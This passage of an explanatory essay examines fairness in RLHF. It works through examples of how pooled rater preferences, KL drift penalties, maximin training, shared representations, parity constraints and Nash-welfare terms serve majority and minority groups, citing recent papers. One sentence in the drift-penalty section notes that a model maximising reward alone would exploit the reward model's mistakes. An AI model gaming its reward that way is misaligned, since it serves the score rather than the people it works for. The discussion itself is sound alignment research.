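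This is a problem when fairness depends on how different people's answers compare. Suppose two users ask the same question. One wants a short answer (style X) and the other wants a detailed one (style Y), but the model can't tell which user is which. A designer who thinks each style should appear once prefers XY and YX to XX and YY. The reward model scores one answer at a time, so the pair's total is s(first) + s(second), and by the doughnut proof no choice of s can produce this preference. A larger network wouldn't help, because it would still score each answer separately.

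### Pooling prompts and pooling raters

Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its basic objective is the average score of the model's answers to the prompts in a training set, so common kinds of prompt count most. Suppose 95% of the prompts are in English and 5% are in Welsh. If a change to the model raises English scores by 1 and lowers Welsh scores by 10, the average rises by 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, so training favours the change.

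Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, try to even out rewards across kinds of data. They add a term to the reward model's training objective that favors equal margins, where a margin is how far the model scores the better answer above the worse one in a comparison. One such term is Jain's index, the square of the sum of n margins, divided by n times the sum of their squares. It equals 1 for margins of 1 and 1, but 16/20 = 0.8 for margins of 1 and 3. The term depends on all the margins together, so the training objective is no longer a sum over comparisons. However, the trained reward model still scores one answer at a time. "Fair" here also refers to categories of data, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which need not correspond to groups of people.

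Training on pooled ratings can make a model ignore the minority of raters. Suppose 70% of raters always choose X and 30% always choose Y. The best-fitting scores put X ahead by log(7/3) ≈ 0.85. The expected score is linear in the model's probability of giving X, so the best policy is to give X every time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that a 51% majority has the same effect. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states the general theorem that maximising the score alone leads the model to give the top-scoring answer with probability 1.

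Now count a user as satisfied when the answer is in the style they want.

| Share of answers in style X | Satisfied in the majority | Satisfied in the minority | Satisfied overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Maximin over the two groups gives the even mix in the bottom row. Among ten users, the seven in the majority lose 3.5 satisfactory answers on average, and the three in the minority gain 1.5. Maximizing Nash welfare also gives the bottom row when weighting the groups equally, since p(1 − p) is highest at p = ½. When weighting each person equally, it gives the middle row, since p⁷(1 − p)³ is highest at p = 0.7. The designer therefore has to decide whether fairness is owed to groups or to individuals, and the choice changes a fifth of the answers.

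The pooled score also differs from a utilitarian sum. Suppose the 70% prefer X only mildly and choose it three times in four, while the 30% badly need Y and choose it 99 times in 100. Together they choose X in 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.01 ≈ 53% of comparisons, so the pooled score ranks X first. Separate reward models for the two groups would put X ahead by log 3 ≈ 1.1 for the majority and Y ahead by log 99 ≈ 4.6 for the minority. Averaging those scores, weighted by group size, puts Y ahead by about 0.6. If people choose more consistently when they care more, which is debatable, pooling loses much of the information about how strongly they feel.

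### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

In practice, developers rarely maximise the score alone, because the model would learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. They subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. The usual penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the model's answers. Here π(y) is the probability that the model now gives answer y, π₀(y) is the starting model's probability, and β sets the penalty's strength. Each answer then effectively scores

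r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))

This score falls as the model gives the answer more often. It therefore depends on the whole distribution of answers, and the objective is no longer linear in the policy. At the best mix, X and Y must have equal penalised scores, because otherwise the model could gain by shifting some probability from one to the other. Setting them equal gives

p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × e^(gap/β)

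where p₀ is the starting model's share of X and the gap is how far X is ahead. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the general version, in which each answer's starting probability is multiplied by e^(r/β) and the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

With raters split 70 to 30, e^gap is 7/3. The final share of X is then:

| Starting share of X | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
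|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 38% | 99.8% |
| 30% | 50% | 70% | 99.95% |
| 50% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 90% | 95% | 98% | 99.998% |

The raters are the same in every cell. The even mix, which is best under maximin, appears only once, because the starting model's lean towards Y happens to cancel the majority's lead. The 70% mix appears when β is 1 and the starting model uses both styles equally, the condition Xiao and colleagues give for matching the raters' shares. When β is 0.1, one of the values in their experiments, the minority's style gets almost no share in any row.

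GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the objective causes the loss of variety, whichever algorithm optimises it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that maximising expected return creates the pressure towards a single outcome, and that the penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning.

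A starting model that never uses a style will never learn to use it, because zero times anything is zero. Xiao and colleagues found something close to this extreme in practice. When they drew two random answers to the same prompt from Llama-2-7B or OPT-1.3B, the model often gave one nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect that length is part of the reason, because a longer answer's probability is a product of more probabilities and so tends to be far lower.

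To fix this, they replace the penalty with a bonus of −log π(y), which rewards variety without reference to a starting model. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r, which is 70% for X and 30% for Y. On OPT-1.3B, the plain version made the text nearly meaningless, so they applied the bonus only to answers that had a reasonably high probability under the starting model. This version brought the models closer to the reward model's preferences than the usual penalty did, reducing the divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

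Matching the raters' shares is a well-defined goal but not always a sensible one. If 30% of raters choose an answer with the wrong dose of a medicine because they didn't check it, the model should not give that dose 30% of the time.

### What single comparisons leave out

The data cannot say which of these goals is right. If X wins 70% of comparisons, at least three different populations could be responsible:

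- 70% of people always want X, and the rest always want Y.
- Everyone slightly prefers X and picks it 70% of the time.
- Everyone wants a model that varies its style, and picks X 70% of the time when they have to choose one.

Using X every time would suit the second population, never satisfy 30% of the first and bore the third. If the developer records who made each choice, repeated choices by the same rater will distinguish the first population from the other two. But the second and third would still look identical, because a rater who must pick X or Y cannot ask for a mixture. To learn whether raters want a mixture, the developer would have to ask them to compare sets of answers, such as ten in style X against five in each style.

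### A separate reward model for each group

The simplest way to protect a minority is to model its preferences separately from the majority's. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, call reward learning fair if it preserves each group's distinct preferences. They simulated 60 raters in three groups, which preferred concise, detailed or technical answers, and collected 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. They compared one reward model trained on the pooled data with three separate models, each trained on a cluster of similar raters.

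The pooled model agreed with the raters 46.9% of the time, and the separate models 67.9% of the time. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Accuracy rose from 56.2% to 63.5% for the group that Gopinadh and colleagues call the majority, and by 27.6 and 32.8 points for the other two groups.

This is weak evidence that majorities dominate, because each group had 20 raters. The pooled model also did worse than chance, so it may have been a poor model. The majority lost nothing partly because the study did not go on to train a language model with its reward models. The method still averages within each cluster. It avoids a conflict between clusters by scoring each cluster's answers separately, which works only if the language model has information about whom it is answering.

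### Maximin training and small minorities

When one policy has to serve everyone, a developer needs a rule for combining the groups' scores. In 2024 Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a reward model for each group and maximises the expected score of the worst-off group. This objective is not additive, because no fixed scores for X and Y make the even mix the only best policy. Training uses the changing weights described earlier, with all the weight on the group whose expected score is currently lowest.

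The drift penalty still matters under maximin. Suppose a satisfactory answer is worth 1 to a user and any other answer is worth 0, and the starting model uses X 90% of the time. If β is 0.1, training reaches the even mix. If β is 1, training stops when the model uses X 77% of the time, because moving further would increase the penalty by more than the minority would gain.

Another weakness is that a small group provides few comparisons. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) note in *SharedRep-RLHF* that the error bound for a group's reward model shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group. If a minority supplies 100 comparisons out of 10,000, its bound is about ten times what it would be with all 10,000. The policy may then be optimized for a reward model that misrepresents what the group wants. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated one of the original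 experiments, MaxMin-RLHF came close to treating the groups equally only once the minority reached about 20%.

Their solution keeps the maximin goal but changes how the reward models learn. All groups' comparisons help train a shared layer, which picks out traits that people may value, such as brevity, so each group has only a few weights of its own to learn. In a film-review task, the simulated majority liked short reviews and the minority liked short, positive ones. In a mathematics task, both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted detailed ones. The table gives the minority's average score.

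| Minority's share of the data | Film reviews: MaxMin | Film reviews: SharedRep | Mathematics: MaxMin | Mathematics: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A maximin policy that used the true rewards scored 0.808 on film reviews and 0.415 on mathematics, well above both methods. Sharing helped most when the minority was small. In mathematics, plain MaxMin did better than sharing at minority shares of 15% and 20%, perhaps because the two groups had less in common. These results cover only the minority and don't measure how much the majority lost.

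### Constraints on the reward model

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) builds the fairness requirement into the reward model. In one version, demographic parity, a reward model is fair if the average probability it assigns to raters' actual choices is about the same in every demographic group. A second version makes this comparison separately for correct and incorrect predictions, and a third makes it among people who are alike in some respect that may legitimately matter, such as age. Training minimises prediction errors plus adjustable penalties for breaking the fairness constraint.

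In the 70/30 example, where the groups want opposite things, a reward model that gives X a 70% chance of winning assigns a probability of 0.7 to the majority's choices and 0.3 to the minority's. Parity requires these probabilities to be equal. If the rater's group isn't an input to the reward model, the only way to make them equal is to give X and Y the same score. The majority then loses its lead, but the minority doesn't get an even mix, because the drift penalty keeps the language model at whatever mix it started with. The parity constraint compares whole groups, so it isn't a sum over raters. But the finished reward model gives each answer one score, and training a language model on it still averages over answers.

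Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, a collection of preferences with information about the participants' backgrounds. They tested the models on BBQ, a set of questions that invite stereotyped answers, by having them choose among the options. With the parity constraint, the bias score on ambiguous questions fell from 14.7 to 6.8 for Gemma-2-2B, from 11.9 to 9.2 for Phi-3-Mini and from 11.4 to 9.1 for Qwen-2.5-1.5B. No version of the constraint reduced accuracy by more than two percentage points.

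The comparison was with the original language models, so some of the improvement may come from training on PRISM and not from the constraint. BBQ also measures stereotyping, not whether each group gets the answers it prefers, and it does not show what the majority of raters gave up.

### A Nash welfare term for equal accuracy

People who disagree about style can still all want accurate facts. *TriAlign* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls a personalised model fair if it is equally accurate for every social group. It cites a test in which a model answered 62% of factual questions correctly with the persona of an Obama supporter and 54% with the persona of a Trump supporter.

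Their objective sums R + λ log(R + ε) over groups, where R is a group's return for a question, λ is the weight of the Nash welfare term, and ε is a small number that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. This is still a sum over groups, of the kind prioritarians use. It is also still a sum over questions, because the logarithm is applied to each question's result before averaging.

A second term does make the reward non-additive. It reduces each group's reward by c times the difference between that group's accuracy and the average. Suppose two groups ask the same question and a correct answer is worth 1. If both answers are right, the total is 2, and if both are wrong, it is 0. If only one is right, each group is ½ away from the average, so the total is 1 − c. If c is above 1, one right answer is worse than none, the same pattern that comparative fairness produced with two doses of medicine.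 If c is below 1, correcting an answer always raises the total.

Nguyen and colleagues simulated 75 social groups and trained Qwen3-4B on recorded conversations between versions of the model answering for different groups. They also trained the model without the Nash term to isolate that term's effect.

| Model | StereoSet: average | StereoSet: worst group | MMLU-Pro: average | MMLU-Pro: worst group |
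|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.317 | 0.217 | 0.767 | 0.714 |
| Without the Nash term | 0.708 | 0.613 | 0.786 | 0.713 |
| Full method | 0.788 | 0.773 | 0.805 | 0.800 |

StereoSet tests for social stereotypes, and MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge. The Nash term raised both the average accuracy and the worst group's accuracy, so the better-served groups as a whole seem to have lost little or no accuracy. This is plausible because, unlike in the 70/30 example, a correct answer for one group takes nothing away from another. But the results average only two runs, and the people were synthetic. When the MMLU-Pro prompts also specified the style each user wanted, the full method still had the highest average, but its worst group was 7.4 points below that average, while several simpler methods kept this gap under 4 points.

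### Weights that follow each group's record

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) aims for similar scores across groups and a high score for the worst-served group. The model answers survey questions by giving a probability for each option, and each group's score measures how close the answer is to that group's distribution of opinions. A single answer can therefore express a 70/30 split, which an answer in style X or Y cannot. Another model predicted the groups' distributions, since many groups had answered only some of the questions.

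APPA gives more weight to groups that have scored poorly so far. A group with a running score of 0.7 gets about 2.7 times the weight of one with 0.8. It then combines the weighted scores with the formula

log(average of e^(weight × score))

This isn't a sum, but it favours unequal scores over equal ones with the same average. With two groups weighted at ½ each, scores of 0 and 1 come to 0.28, while scores of 0.5 and 0.5 come to 0.25. Only the changing weights can push towards equality, so APPA is best understood as re-weighting. Once the groups' scores are nearly equal, the method switches to a plain average.

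Srewa and colleagues compared APPA with averaging the groups' scores and with taking the lowest score for each answer. The second rule identifies the worst-off group separately for each answer, as ex post fairness does, while MaxMin-RLHF first averages each group's scores over answers, as ex ante fairness does. In the 70/30 example, X and Y each leave one group with 0, so the second rule scores them equally and provides no basis for training the model to prefer either.

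On questions from international surveys, the worst-served country's score rose from between 0.66 and 0.72 with the original models to between 0.81 and 0.84 with APPA, where 1 is a perfect match. APPA had the highest average and minimum for all three models tested. Results for demographic groups in the United States were more mixed. For the smallest model, taking the lowest score produced a higher average than APPA (0.82 compared with 0.78). For another model, on a ranking task, taking the lowest score gave the worst-served group 0.294, compared with 0.285 under APPA, but the average was much lower (0.434 compared with 0.499). APPA improved the worst group's score by up to 28% over plain averaging, but some demographic groups did better under averaging.

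### The case for averaging

Averaging needs one reward model and no information about who the raters are. If each satisfied user counts equally, it also does the most good in the 70/30 example, because the even mix gives two more people in every ten an answer they didn't want. Someone who accepts Harsanyi's premises has a principled reason to prefer the result of averaging.

The strongest objection to the alternatives is that their results depend on how people are divided into groups, while an average over people does not. Suppose the 30% turn out to be two groups of 15%, one wanting detailed answers with examples and the other wanting detailed answers without examples. Maximin over three groups gives each style a third of the answers, so the majority's share falls from a half to a third although nobody's preferences have changed. Finer divisions would reduce it further.

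There is also no neutral way to find the right groups. Mukherjee and colleagues assume that the developer already knows which group each rater belongs to. In a simulation with only three groups, Gopinadh and colleagues inferred the groups from the raters' choices. Their clusters scored 0.443 on a measure of agreement with the true groups, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Real people belong to many groups at once, and may not want a developer to record their religion or politics.

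These are good reasons to distrust maximin over arbitrary groups, but they don't make the pooled score fair. A developer who averages also makes a choice about groups, by letting each group's influence depend on how many raters it happens to supply. If 70% of the raters want X but only 40% of the users do, pooling favours a minority of users.

For style, the better solution is often for the model to ask each user what they want. The reward can then depend on the user as well as the answer, and everyone in the 70/30 example can be satisfied. As with virtue and happiness, a sum over people works once it scores two features of each person's case together, here the person's preference and the answer they get. This doesn't help when everyone has to read the same answer, such as a public summary of a political dispute. A developer then still has to choose between serving users best on average and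 doing the most for the worst-served group.
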